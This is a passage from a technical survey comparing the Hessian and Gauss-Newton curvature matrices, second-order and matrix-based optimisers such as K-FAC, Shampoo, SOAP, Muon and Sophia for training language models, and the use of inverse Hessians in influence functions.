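Martens's 2014 paper gives several reasons for preferring G to H, under a heading that calls them speculation:

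- A loss with a lower bound cannot keep curving downward, so negative curvature is a poor guide to a long step. An error in positive curvature does less harm, since at worst the quadratic model underestimates how much the loss will rise.
- Each example's contribution to G is PSD, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel. A small batch should therefore estimate G more reliably than H.
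- R depends on the sign of the errors and on the curvature of the activation functions, and both can change over a short distance. G stays PSD everywhere.

The earlier pair of examples with targets 0 and 2 illustrates the second reason. At (0.9, 0.9), H's curvature along (1, 1) is 2.43 for the first example and 0.43 for the second. G's curvature is 1.62 for both, because G does not depend on the targets under squared error.

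Martens also says that G and H are equal for ReLU networks wherever H exists, but he overlooks the products of weights in different layers, which generally make R nonzero.

Martens cites experiments by Schraudolph, by Vinyals and Povey, and from the 2010 paper as evidence that G works better in practice. But the 2014 paper leaves open why G does so much better than Newton's method.

### Full Gauss-Newton on language models

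Abreu and colleagues asked how much the full Gauss-Newton matrix could improve language model training if computation were no obstacle. They trained LLaMA-style models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. Every run started from a model warmed up with AdamW on 5% of the standard amount of training data for its size.

They could not store G, so they used the linearised network. Each Gauss-Newton step works as follows:

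1. Linearise the network around its current weights.
2. Replace the cross-entropy on this linear network with its second-order approximation. The exact minimiser of the resulting quadratic is the Gauss-Newton step.
3. Minimise the quadratic approximately with many small steps of Muon, a recent optimizer for language models.
4. Evaluate the real loss at five fractions of the proposed update, from the whole of it down to a quarter, and keep the best.

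The next inner minimisation starts from the weights proposed before the line search shortened the update. Line search was essential for stable training.

In the main experiment, Abreu and colleagues counted the updates needed to bring the 150-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.25. They gave each main optimizer a batch so large that increasing it further would save few or no updates. They also tested a layerwise version of Gauss-Newton, which ignores curvature between layers, and SOAP, an optimizer that approximates each layer's curvature.

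| Method | Tokens per batch | Updates to loss 3.25 | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

AdamW also used batches of 40 million tokens. Each token total is the product of the two preceding columns, and the Muon count comes from the reported 16-fold advantage of full Gauss-Newton.

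The layerwise method needed only 1.4 times as many updates with half the batch size, which is encouraging for methods that use less computation. The result is also consistent with R being absent from the within-layer blocks of the Hessian in ReLU networks, although attention layers are an exception.

Each of the 54 updates uses a batch of 240 million tokens, which the inner Muon optimizer processes 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens at a time. An update therefore takes about 1,800 sequential Muon steps, and the 54 updates together take nearly 100,000. Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with this small batch size as an upper limit on their method's performance, and they present the work as a study of what is possible, not as a practical optimizer.

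Their implementation was about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Reaching a loss of 3.25 took 15 to 30 days with SOAP and both Gauss-Newton versions, compared with two to three days with AdamW and Muon.

In a second experiment, every method trained on the same 3 billion tokens. SOAP and Gauss-Newton performed about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton was better with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 updates, while AdamW finished above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 only with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Gauss-Newton's advantage therefore comes largely from using very large batches efficiently.

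Abreu and colleagues also tried keeping the full cross-entropy on the linearised network instead of its quadratic approximation. This made little difference to the final loss, although the runs no longer needed a line search. They conclude that higher-order terms of the loss may not be critical for fast convergence. But this comparison does not test the effect of R, because both versions treat the network as linear. They did not run the exact Hessian, with or without a correction for its negative eigenvalues, so although their results show that G is very useful, they do not establish whether including R would help.

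They suspect that their inner optimizer did not find the exact Gauss-Newton step. A more accurate solution might do better, but it might also do worse, because stopping early can act as damping.

### What G leaves out

Dropping R can discard the only information about how to leave a bad region. At (0.3, −0.3) in the two-weight network, H has curvature −1.09 along (1, 1), but the slope and G's curvature in that direction are both zero. Gauss-Newton steps therefore stay on the line w₁ = −w₂, where the output is never positive and so cannot reach the target of 1. Without damping, the weights jump around on this line indefinitely. With δ = 1, they move to (0.023, −0.023) in the first step and converge to the saddle at the origin. A trust-region method that uses H can escape by adding a component along (1, 1) to its step.

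A small random displacement would normally let the method leave this line, as with gradient descent. Near the saddle, G is almost zero, so damped Gauss-Newton behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/δ. From (0.001, 0.001) with δ = 0.5, the weights roughly triple at each step and pass 0.3 in six steps. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) warns that Gauss-Newton may converge to a saddle when the loss is not zero. This is correct, but the two-weight example suggests that it requires an unusual starting point or heavy damping.

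The more serious objection concerns regions where hidden units duplicate each other. *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning* (Mizutani and Dreyfus, 2010) considers two hidden units with identical incoming weights. Their outputs are equal, so two columns of J are equal and G is singular. Gradient descent often plateaus in such regions.

Consider two changes to these units. The first raises one outgoing weight and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The second moves their biases in opposite directions. For these two changes, H reduces to the matrix

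[0, q ; q, τ]

where q is the sum over examples of the error times the slope of the units' activation function, and τ is the curvature along the second change. The determinant is −q², so one eigenvalue is negative whenever q is not zero. G has a zero in place of q, because the first change does not affect the output. H therefore has negative curvature in exactly the kind of region where G is singular.

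One of their examples is a classification problem with three data points, which earlier work had used to illustrate local minima. From a supposedly trapped starting point, they found a direction of negative curvature along which the loss falls all the way to a solution. This direction is perpendicular to the gradient, so the loss has no slope along it at the start. They acknowledge that their examples are tiny and free of noise, so the results are evidence that useful negative curvature exists, but not that large networks need it.

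Mizutani and Dreyfus also recall a result by Powell in which undamped Gauss-Newton with a line search converges to a non-stationary point. This can happen because a nearly singular G turns the step almost perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose the slopes along two eigenvectors are 1 and 0.001, and G's eigenvalues are 1 and 0.000001. The step is then (−1, −1000), at 89.9 degrees to the downhill direction. A line search may have to shorten this step so much that it barely reduces the loss. With damping δ = 0.1, the step is about (−0.91, −0.01), close to the downhill direction.

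G also approximates H least accurately when the errors are large. For squared error, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) bounds the difference R between H and G by the sum of the absolute errors times the largest curvature of any output. The two-weight network reaches this bound, since its R has eigenvalues e and −e. *Distributed Hessian-Free Optimization for Deep Neural Network* (2016) proposes a hybrid method partly because G approximates H well only near a minimum.

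Best McKay and colleagues measured how much omitting R changes the step in a small regression network. At points along a Muon training run, they compared the Gauss-Newton direction with the Newton direction computed after setting H's negative eigenvalues to zero. The cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the network's outputs was 0.31 at a loss of 0.01 and 0.90 at a loss of 0.00001, where 1 means the same direction. Along the training path of Newton's method, the values were 0.24 and 0.65, so Newton's method seemed to stay in regions where R was larger.

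R therefore changes the step most when the loss is high, but including it does not necessarily help. On the Allen-Cahn equation, a standard test for physics-informed networks, their Newton's method failed to train even with twice as many iterations as Gauss-Newton. A method that keeps the negative eigenvalues, such as saddle-free Newton, might still use R better early in training. Abreu and colleagues' runs provide little evidence about the earliest phase because they began after the AdamW warm-up.

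### Convergence theory

Best McKay and colleagues explain Gauss-Newton's advantage by following the errors instead of the weights. Let r be the vector of errors on all training examples, with squared error as the loss, and let J be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes r at the rate −JJᵀr, so some errors shrink much more slowly than others if JJᵀ has small eigenvalues. Gauss-Newton changes r at the rate −r if the network has enough independent weights to adjust each output separately, so every error shrinks at the same relative rate.

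In the two-weight network, gradient descent shrinks the error at a relative rate of w₁² + w₂², which is 0.18 at (0.3, 0.3) and nearly zero close to the saddle. For Gauss-Newton, the rate is 1 at both points. These rates apply only to infinitesimal steps. Real steps are larger, so a better rate does not guarantee a good step, as the jump from 0.001 to 500 showed.

Cayci (2024), in *A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proves convergence for networks with one trained hidden layer. If the network has fewer weights than training examples, undamped Gauss-Newton approaches the best available predictor exponentially fast, at a rate that does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of G. With more weights than examples, G is singular and damping is unavoidable. The method then uses (1 − ρ)JᵀJ + ρI, and under squared error the excess loss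 shrinks at a rate of at least

2λ² / (ρ + (1 − ρ)λ²)

where λ² is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Setting ρ to 1 gives gradient descent, with a rate of 2λ². If λ² is 0.0001, reducing ρ from 1 to 0.0001 raises the guaranteed rate from 0.0002 to about 1. The proof requires the weights to stay near their initial values, which a sufficiently wide or suitably scaled network ensures.

*Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) extends the analysis to deep networks, minibatches and damping, without assuming that JJᵀ is well conditioned. After k steps, the bound on the average excess loss is the sum of a term that shrinks roughly as (log k)/k and a term proportional to 1/√m, where m is the network's width. More training does not remove the second term, which comes from the network's own curvature. That curvature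 shrinks as the network gets wider, so the guarantee is strongest where R is small.

In *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues (2024) prove convergence in a more general non-convex setting, but only to an approximate stationary point, which could be a saddle. Their method uses the low rank of G to compute the damped step exactly. With 32 examples and 10 classes, it solves a system of 320 equations, however many weights the network has. The system grows with the number of classes, which is a serious obstacle for a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

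The conditions for faster convergence are also hard to verify in realistic training. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) proves that a Gauss-Newton flow can reach a global minimum if J stays well conditioned and the set of functions the network can represent has a suitable shape. The paper acknowledges this difficulty, and also that networks with more weights than data often need damping.

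## Which of these methods are cheap enough to train large language models?

AdamW and Muon need little enough computation and memory to train the largest language models, and SOAP is also practical if there is enough memory. All three build their preconditioners from gradients, without estimating the Hessian, in ways that rule out negative eigenvalues. Sophia does estimate curvature and adds little computation, but a later benchmark with careful tuning did not reproduce its reported advantage over AdamW.

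AdamW is the usual baseline. For each weight, it keeps a moving average m of the gradient and a moving average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Because v is an average of squares, it cannot be negative.

### AdaHessian and Sophia

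The curvature matrix that takes the least compute and memory is diagonal, with one number per weight. *ADAHESSIAN* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) keeps Adam's formula but replaces the squared gradient with d², where d is Hutchinson's random estimate of the weight's diagonal Hessian entry. Squaring removes the sign, so an estimate of −0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.5.

Squaring before averaging also changes what the method measures. If the weights stay fixed, the average of d² for weight i approaches the sum of the squared entries in row i of H. The square root of this sum is the length of the row, which can be much larger than the diagonal entry. In the two-weight network at (0.3, 0.3), the row includes the interaction between the layers, which keeps the step from being far too long, as SASSHA's absolute values also do. AdaHessian also averages d over small groups of weights before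 squaring, which weakens this effect in a large network.

In the original experiments, AdaHessian reached 70.1% accuracy with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, compared with 64.5% for Adam and 70.0% for stochastic gradient descent. Shin and colleagues later tuned several optimizers on CIFAR-100 and found AdaHessian slightly less accurate than stochastic gradient descent, at 68.1% against 69.3%. AdaHessian also needs a Hessian-vector product at every step. According to *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), this more than doubles the computation per step relative to AdamW.

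Sophia reduces this cost by estimating the diagonal only every 10 steps and averaging the estimates into a value h for each weight. The update is

θ ← θ − η · clip(m / max(γh, ε), 1)

Here γ is a scaling constant, ε is 10⁻¹², and clip limits each entry to between −1 and 1. Suppose m is 0.01 and γ is 0.05. If h is 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the weight changes by −0.4η. If h is −0.5, the maximum is ε and the ratio is ten billion, which clipping reduces to 1, so the weight changes by −η. A negative h therefore produces a downhill step of length η, whatever its magnitude. Very small positive values of h have the same effect.

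Liu and colleagues recommend choosing γ so that only 10% to 50% of the weights are not clipped. At least half the weights therefore take these fixed-length steps in any iteration, using only the sign of m.

Sophia has two versions. In *Second-Order, First-Class*, Korbit and Zanon (2026) classify Sophia-H as estimating the diagonal of H and Sophia-G as estimating the diagonal of G. Sophia-G draws labels for a batch of B examples from the model's predictions, computes the gradient of the average loss, squares each entry and multiplies by B, so its estimate is never negative. With labels drawn this way, each example's expected gradient is zero, so the products of different examples' gradients average to zero and leave the diagonal of G.

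The diagonals of H and G are equal for a ReLU network away from the kinks, so the two versions of Sophia differ only in their noise there. The diagonals can differ for a language model with attention and smooth activations. Sophia-G reached a lower validation loss than Sophia-H on all three sizes of GPT-2 that Liu and colleagues trained, for example 2.524 against 2.554 with 770 million parameters. This fits the earlier evidence that dropping R does little harm, but Sophia-G used 240 examples per estimate, compared with 32 for Sophia-H.

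### K-FAC

A diagonal matrix omits all interactions between weights. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, approximates the interactions within each layer. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a, of length n, by an m × n weight matrix W. If b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wa, the gradient with respect to W is baᵀ. Stacking the columns of this matrix gives the vector a ⊗ b, where the Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of its first factor with that entry times the whole second factor.

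Under cross-entropy, with labels drawn from the model's predictions, the layer's Gauss-Newton block is the average of

(a ⊗ b)(a ⊗ b)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ

K-FAC replaces this average of products with a product of averages, S_in ⊗ S_out, where S_in is the average of aaᵀ and S_out is the average of bbᵀ. The replacement is exact if aaᵀ and bbᵀ are uncorrelated across examples. A language model applies the same weights to every token in a sequence, so a practical version also has to treat the tokens as separate examples or make a similar simplification.

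S_in and S_out are averages of outer products, so neither has a negative eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of their Kronecker product are the products αᵢβⱼ of their own eigenvalues, so they cannot be negative either. The inverse also factorises. If D is the layer's gradient arranged as an m × n matrix, the step is

−S_out⁻¹ D S_in⁻¹

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Gauss-Newton block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million.

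Damping is less convenient, because S_in ⊗ S_out + δI is not a Kronecker product. Exact damping is still possible if we compute the eigenvectors of both factors and divide each component of the gradient in that basis by αᵢβⱼ + δ. Adding √δI to each factor takes less computation, but the divisor becomes (αᵢ + √δ)(βⱼ + √δ), whose extra terms √δ(αᵢ + βⱼ) make the damping stronger than intended. In the two-weight network at (0.3, 0.3), one factor of each layer's block is 1 and the other is 0.09. With δ = 0.25, the damped curvature is 0.34 under the exact method and 0.885 under the approximation, so an exactly damped step moves both weights to 1.10, while the approximation moves them only to 0.61.

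EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue αᵢβⱼ with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector. These averages are more accurate than the products and are never negative.

K-FAC still leaves out the interactions between layers. In the two-weight network each layer has one weight, so undamped K-FAC divides the gradient by 0.09 and moves the weights to 3.33. This step is twice as long as the Gauss-Newton step, which moves them to 1.82. Each layer's step alone would correct the whole linearised error, so the two steps together make twice the needed correction.

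### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Shampoo needs neither the Hessian nor labels drawn from the model. It accumulates two matrices from each layer's ordinary gradient D, S_row from DDᵀ and S_col from DᵀD, and updates the weights by

W ← W − η S_row^(−1/4) D S_col^(−1/4)

For any vector x, xᵀDDᵀx is the squared length of Dᵀx, so S_row is PSD whatever the shape of the loss. The same argument applies to S_col. Adding a small constant handles zero eigenvalues, and there are no negative ones to correct.

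SOAP rotates the gradient into the eigenbasis of S_row and S_col, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. If the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, SOAP is the same as AdamW. Like EK-FAC, SOAP uses a Kronecker-product basis with separately measured scales, but it divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, as Adam does.

Muon stores no curvature matrix. It factors the momentum matrix M, a moving average of D, as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular unit columns and Σ contains the singular values. It then sets every singular value to 1 and steps along −UVᵀ. The inner product of UVᵀ and M is the sum of the singular values, which are never negative, so the step always goes downhill if M is taken as the gradient.

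Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with Newton-Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, give the standard version, which scales M down and then applies the following formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each singular value goes through the same polynomial. A value that starts at 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. A value that starts at 1 also ends at 0.70, so the iteration removes a hundredfold difference.

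*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) points out that Shampoo becomes Muon when neither method averages over time. If D = UΣVᵀ, the two fourth roots in Shampoo's formula each divide by √Σ, leaving UVᵀ.

Each layer of the two-weight network is a 1 × 1 matrix, so Muon without averaging moves each weight by η in the direction opposite to its gradient's sign. Adam and fully clipped Sophia do the same. With η = 0.1, all three move the weights from (0.001, 0.001) past 0.3 in three steps. Saddle-free Newton takes nine steps, and gradient descent takes about 60. An optimizer whose step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient can therefore leave a saddle quickly without measuring negative curvature. But its steps don't shrink near a minimum, so the learning rate has to fall during training.

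### Is Shampoo an approximate Gauss-Newton method?

In *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*, Morwani, Shapira and Vyas (2024) show that the square of Shampoo's approximation equals one step of power iteration towards the best Kronecker approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Power iteration multiplies repeatedly by a matrix until the dominant component stands out. They also show that one step is already close to the best approximation on a range of datasets and architectures.

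The K-FAC factors help explain the result. If K-FAC's assumption holds and D is a single-example gradient with a label drawn from the model, the average of DDᵀ is proportional to S_out and the average of DᵀD is proportional to S_in. Shampoo's matrices then contain the same information about the layer's Gauss-Newton block as K-FAC's. But Shampoo rescales the gradient much less strongly, because it takes inverse fourth roots where K-FAC takes full inverses. If the eigenvalues of the block vary by a factor of 10,000, K-FAC's rescaling varies by a factor of 10,000 and Shampoo's by a factor of 10.

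The training gradients also differ from the ones this argument requires. Shampoo uses the real labels, as the empirical Fisher does, and computes outer products from whole-batch gradients. The expected outer product of a batch gradient is ḡḡᵀ plus the single-example covariance divided by the batch size, where ḡ is the full gradient. If the labels were drawn from the model, ḡ would be zero and the covariance would equal G. With real labels and a very large batch, ḡḡᵀ can dominate, and it describes the current slope more than the curvature. Shampoo and Muon work well with large batches, so it is hard to attribute their success there to an accurate approximation of G.

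### Memory and time per step

The table compares the storage each method needs for one 4,096 × 21,504 feedforward matrix from an 8-billion-parameter model that Khona and colleagues trained. The figures for K-FAC and Shampoo include momentum but no stored inverses.

| Method | What prevents negative values | Stored numbers per weight |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | squares the gradients | 2 |
| AdaHessian | squares the diagonal estimates | 2 |
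| Sophia | sets a positive floor, then clips | 2 |
| K-FAC | averages outer products | 6.4 |
| Shampoo | sums products of gradients | 6.4 |
| SOAP | squares the gradients in a rotated basis | 12.9 |
| Muon | sets every singular value to about 1 | 1 |

The larger factor in K-FAC, Shampoo or SOAP has 462 million entries, about five times as many as the weight matrix. Implementations can save memory by splitting large matrices into blocks, but this loses the interactions between blocks. Liu and colleagues say that using K-FAC on language models takes a lot of resources.

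Muon needs the least memory but requires extra computation. For a square matrix of width d, five Newton-Schulz steps take about 30d³ operations, while the forward and backward passes take about 6d² per token. With T tokens per batch, the overhead is therefore about 5d/T. This is 47% for a width of 384 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, but less than 0.1% for a width of 4,096 and a batch of 25 million tokens.

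SOAP and Muon are harder than AdamW to split across GPUs when training large models. AdamW treats every weight separately, so engineers can divide its data any way they like, but SOAP and Muon need whole matrices. Khona and colleagues therefore assign complete layers to different GPUs and send the updated weights during the next forward pass, which hides much of the communication time.

SOAP can also become unstable when it reuses old eigenvectors to save computation. The reference version refreshes them about every 10 steps, without using the current gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this made a 621-million-parameter model oscillate before eventually recovering, and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge. Refreshing at every step was not enough unless the calculation also included the current gradient. A better estimate of the gradient covariance reduced the remaining spikes in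 the loss. Khona and colleagues attribute the instability to out-of-date gradient statistics. Negative eigenvalues were not the cause, since SOAP's preconditioner had none in any of these runs.

### Comparisons with careful tuning

Liu and colleagues reported that Sophia needed half as many steps as AdamW on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, with less than 5% extra time per step. The first independent test, *No Train No Gain* (2023), used different architectures. It added Sophia to existing training code for BERT and T5, two earlier types of language model. Sophia failed numerically on BERT and diverged or performed poorly on T5 until adjustments were made.

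Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned 11 optimizers separately on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters, then extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. They found no significant speed-up from Sophia below 500 million parameters. They attribute the difference from the original Sophia result to the original code, which did not fully shuffle the training data and so made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Sophia paper, which makes the negative result more convincing.

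Many other optimizer papers also used weak baselines. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many of these papers had copied. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. Muon, SOAP and other methods that multiply gradients by matrices were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon's average score on downstream tasks was no better than AdamW's. Muon was the best of these methods with moderate amounts of data, but SOAP was better when training used at least eight times the standard amount for the model's size.

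*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two modified versions of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own results to batch size. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Noise is a larger problem in small batches, and the modified versions of Adam reduce noise.

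An optimizer that needs fewer tokens can still take longer to train a model. Akhtar and colleagues compared Muon and AdamW on language models with 18 million and 34 million parameters, using 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. With equal data, Muon's final test loss was 5% and 7% lower than AdamW's. With equal training time, AdamW had the lower average loss over the run, by 7% and 3%, because Muon's optimizer step took more than half of that time. By the estimate above, the small batches used here are the worst case for Muon, so this result should not carry over to large models. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning when only one randomly chosen setting was tried.

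Khona and colleagues tested much larger models. The largest had 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token. They trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, with at least 25 million tokens per batch. Muon and SOAP reached a lower loss than AdamW and continued to train well at batch sizes where AdamW got worse. SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. The effect on downstream tasks was mixed. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with a doubled batch size scored 63.5 on coding against 59.0 for AdamW, but 80.8 on mathematics against 84.0.

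These results go against the prediction by Wen and colleagues that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They extrapolated from much smaller models and batches, and assumed less data per parameter. However, the larger study, by Khona and colleagues, had weaker controls. It transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching update sizes instead of tuning each one fully, and it does not express the improvement as a speed-up. Muon's advantage with very large batches seems real, but there is no good estimate of its size at that scale.

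A lower pretraining loss may not be the right target either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) trained models on 2.4 billion to 38.4 billion tokens. The Muon models always had lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models were better after fine-tuning.

### What the large models of 2026 use

In May 2026, Ranganath still described AdamW as the reference optimizer for most language-model training. Muon has become the main alternative. Wen and colleagues note that Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, reports that GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining. These four models all have open weights, so they provide little evidence about which optimizers closed models were trained with.

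Models trained with Muon usually still use AdamW for some of their weights. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes an open Portuguese model, applied Muon to the attention and feedforward matrices and AdamW to the embeddings and normalisation layers. In an earlier trial on about 25 billion tokens, the size of the gradient fluctuated less from step to step with this combination than with AdamW alone (a volatility of 0.077 compared with 0.191).

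### Does curvature between layers matter?

K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all ignore interactions between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested whether this is reasonable by multiplying the Hessian H by a random vector v. For each transformer layer, they then set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied again, and compared the layer's part of the two products. If all of H's entries between layers were zero, these parts would match, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

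For a Qwen model with 600 million parameters, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine was 0.31. For a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, the error was 1.21 and the cosine was 0.004. Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations "can fail catastrophically". But in experiments by Abreu and colleagues, layerwise Gauss-Newton trained a language model almost as well as full Gauss-Newton.

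A random vector gives every entry of H the same expected weight, so the squared cosine in the first test is roughly the within-layer share of the sum of H's squared entries. For the Qwen model, this share is about 10%. If all pairs of its 28 layers had equally large blocks, the share would be 3.6% and the cosine would be about 0.19. Within-layer curvature is therefore stronger than an even spread would give, but most of the sum comes from entries between layers.

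The result for the coding model is less reliable. With an exact Hessian, the omitted part of the product should on average have a norm no larger than that of the full product, so the relative error should be at most about 1. An error of 1.21 with a cosine near zero suggests that numerical noise contributed substantially to the result.

The two experiments also used different matrices. In a ReLU network, R lies entirely between layers, so removing the between-layer blocks from H removes all of R as well as part of G. Layerwise Gauss-Newton has already dropped R and loses only the between-layer part of G. The two-weight network at (0.3, 0.3) shows how much this matters. The within-layer entries of H and G are both 0.09, and the comparison here covers the whole product:

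| Matrix | Vector | Full product | Within-layer product | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | (1, 0) | (0.09, −0.82) | (0.09, 0) | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| G | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0.09, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| H | (1, 1) | (−0.73, −0.73) | (0.09, 0.09) | 1.12 | −1 |
| G | (1, 1) | (0.18, 0.18) | (0.09, 0.09) | 0.50 | 1 |

The gradient lies along (1, 1), and removing the between-layer entries from G halves G's product with that vector. The layerwise step therefore points the same way as the full Gauss-Newton step but is twice as long, and a line search can correct this completely. Abreu and colleagues did have to add shorter steps to the line search to keep layerwise training stable. Removing the between-layer entries from H reverses the sign of the curvature. The result approximates H poorly, but it turns the uphill Newton step into a downhill one.

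The layerwise and full Gauss-Newton steps don't always point in the same direction. At (0.4, 0.2), the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Both still point downhill, and the layerwise step again makes twice the correction needed to cancel the linearised error. A training method can tolerate such differences because it computes a new gradient after every step, so later steps can correct the error.

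The two results are therefore compatible. Granziol and Juarev show that a block-diagonal matrix approximates H poorly when a calculation needs the product Hv itself. Their blocks contain whole transformer layers, so K-FAC, which uses a separate block for each weight matrix, discards even more entries. Abreu and colleagues show that an optimizer can make good progress without the entries outside the blocks, at least for models of 150 million parameters trained with very large batches. Neither group applied the random-vector test to G, so it is unclear how much of G lies in the entries that link different layers of a large language model.

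## What happens to influence functions and other estimators that invert the Hessian?

An optimizer computes a new gradient after every step, so later steps can correct a bad one. An influence function uses the inverse Hessian only once, after training, so its errors go uncorrected. A negative eigenvalue can reverse the sign of the estimate or make the usual algorithm for computing it diverge. Researchers avoid both problems by inverting the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G + δI instead of the Hessian H. This works for models with tens of billions of parameters, but the result no longer estimates the effect of retraining without a given example, which was the original purpose of influence functions.

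### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017. Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and ℓₘ(θ) the loss on example m. Giving example m a little extra weight ε moves the minimiser of the loss to

θ(ε) = argmin L(θ) + ε ℓₘ(θ)

Hong and colleagues start from the stationarity condition, which says that the gradient is zero at every point on this path:

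∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓₘ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓₘ = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. If f is a quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test example, the chain rule predicts that removal changes f by about

(1/N) ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓₘ

Once we have H⁻¹∇f, we can compute each training example's influence score by taking the dot product with that example's gradient, instead of retraining the model separately for each example.

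The derivation can fail in several ways:

- If training stopped early, ∇L is not zero at the trained weights, so the stationarity condition is false even at ε = 0.
- If H is singular, the equation for dθ/dε has no unique solution. This can happen even at a perfect fit. At (1, 1) in the two-weight network, H has eigenvalues 2 and 0.
- If the gradient is zero but H is indefinite, the formula tracks the movement of a saddle point, and retraining would almost never end there.
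- If the loss has several minima, retraining may reach a different one, which a derivative at the old minimum cannot predict.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) notes that a strongly convex loss, such as that of regularised logistic regression, avoids these problems. Neural networks usually have several of them at once. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that stopping training early often leaves the Hessian singular or indefinite.

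### A negative eigenvalue reverses part of the score

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the components of ∇f and ∇ℓₘ along eigenvector i. The influence score is then

(1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ/λᵢ

Suppose f is a test loss and aᵢbᵢ is positive. If λᵢ is also positive, this direction contributes an increase in the test loss when we remove the example, so the example counts as helpful. If λᵢ is negative, the same gradients make it count as harmful.

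The two-weight network at (0.3, 0.3) is an extreme case. Its only training example has a gradient of (−0.273, −0.273), which lies entirely along the direction with eigenvalue −0.73. The formula predicts that giving this example more weight will increase its own loss, at a rate of −∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ = +0.20. If the Hessian were positive definite, the predicted rate would be negative, because ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ would be positive.

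Gradient descent responds in the opposite way. Suppose we train for T steps with learning rate η on a fixed quadratic, and give the example a small extra weight ε throughout. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the weights move by −ε times the example's gradient component times

η[1 + (1 − ηλ) + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)ᵀ⁻¹]

If λ is positive and η is small enough, this sum approaches 1/λ as T grows, as the influence function predicts. If λ is negative, every term is positive and the sum grows without limit. For λ = −0.73, η = 0.1 and 10 steps, the sum is 1.40, while 1/λ is −1.37. The inverse therefore gives the wrong sign for a model that stopped training in a region of negative curvature.

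The terms with eigenvalues near zero dominate the sum, as they do in a Newton step, so the sign of the score can depend on the eigenvalues whose signs are hardest to measure.

### LiSSA diverges

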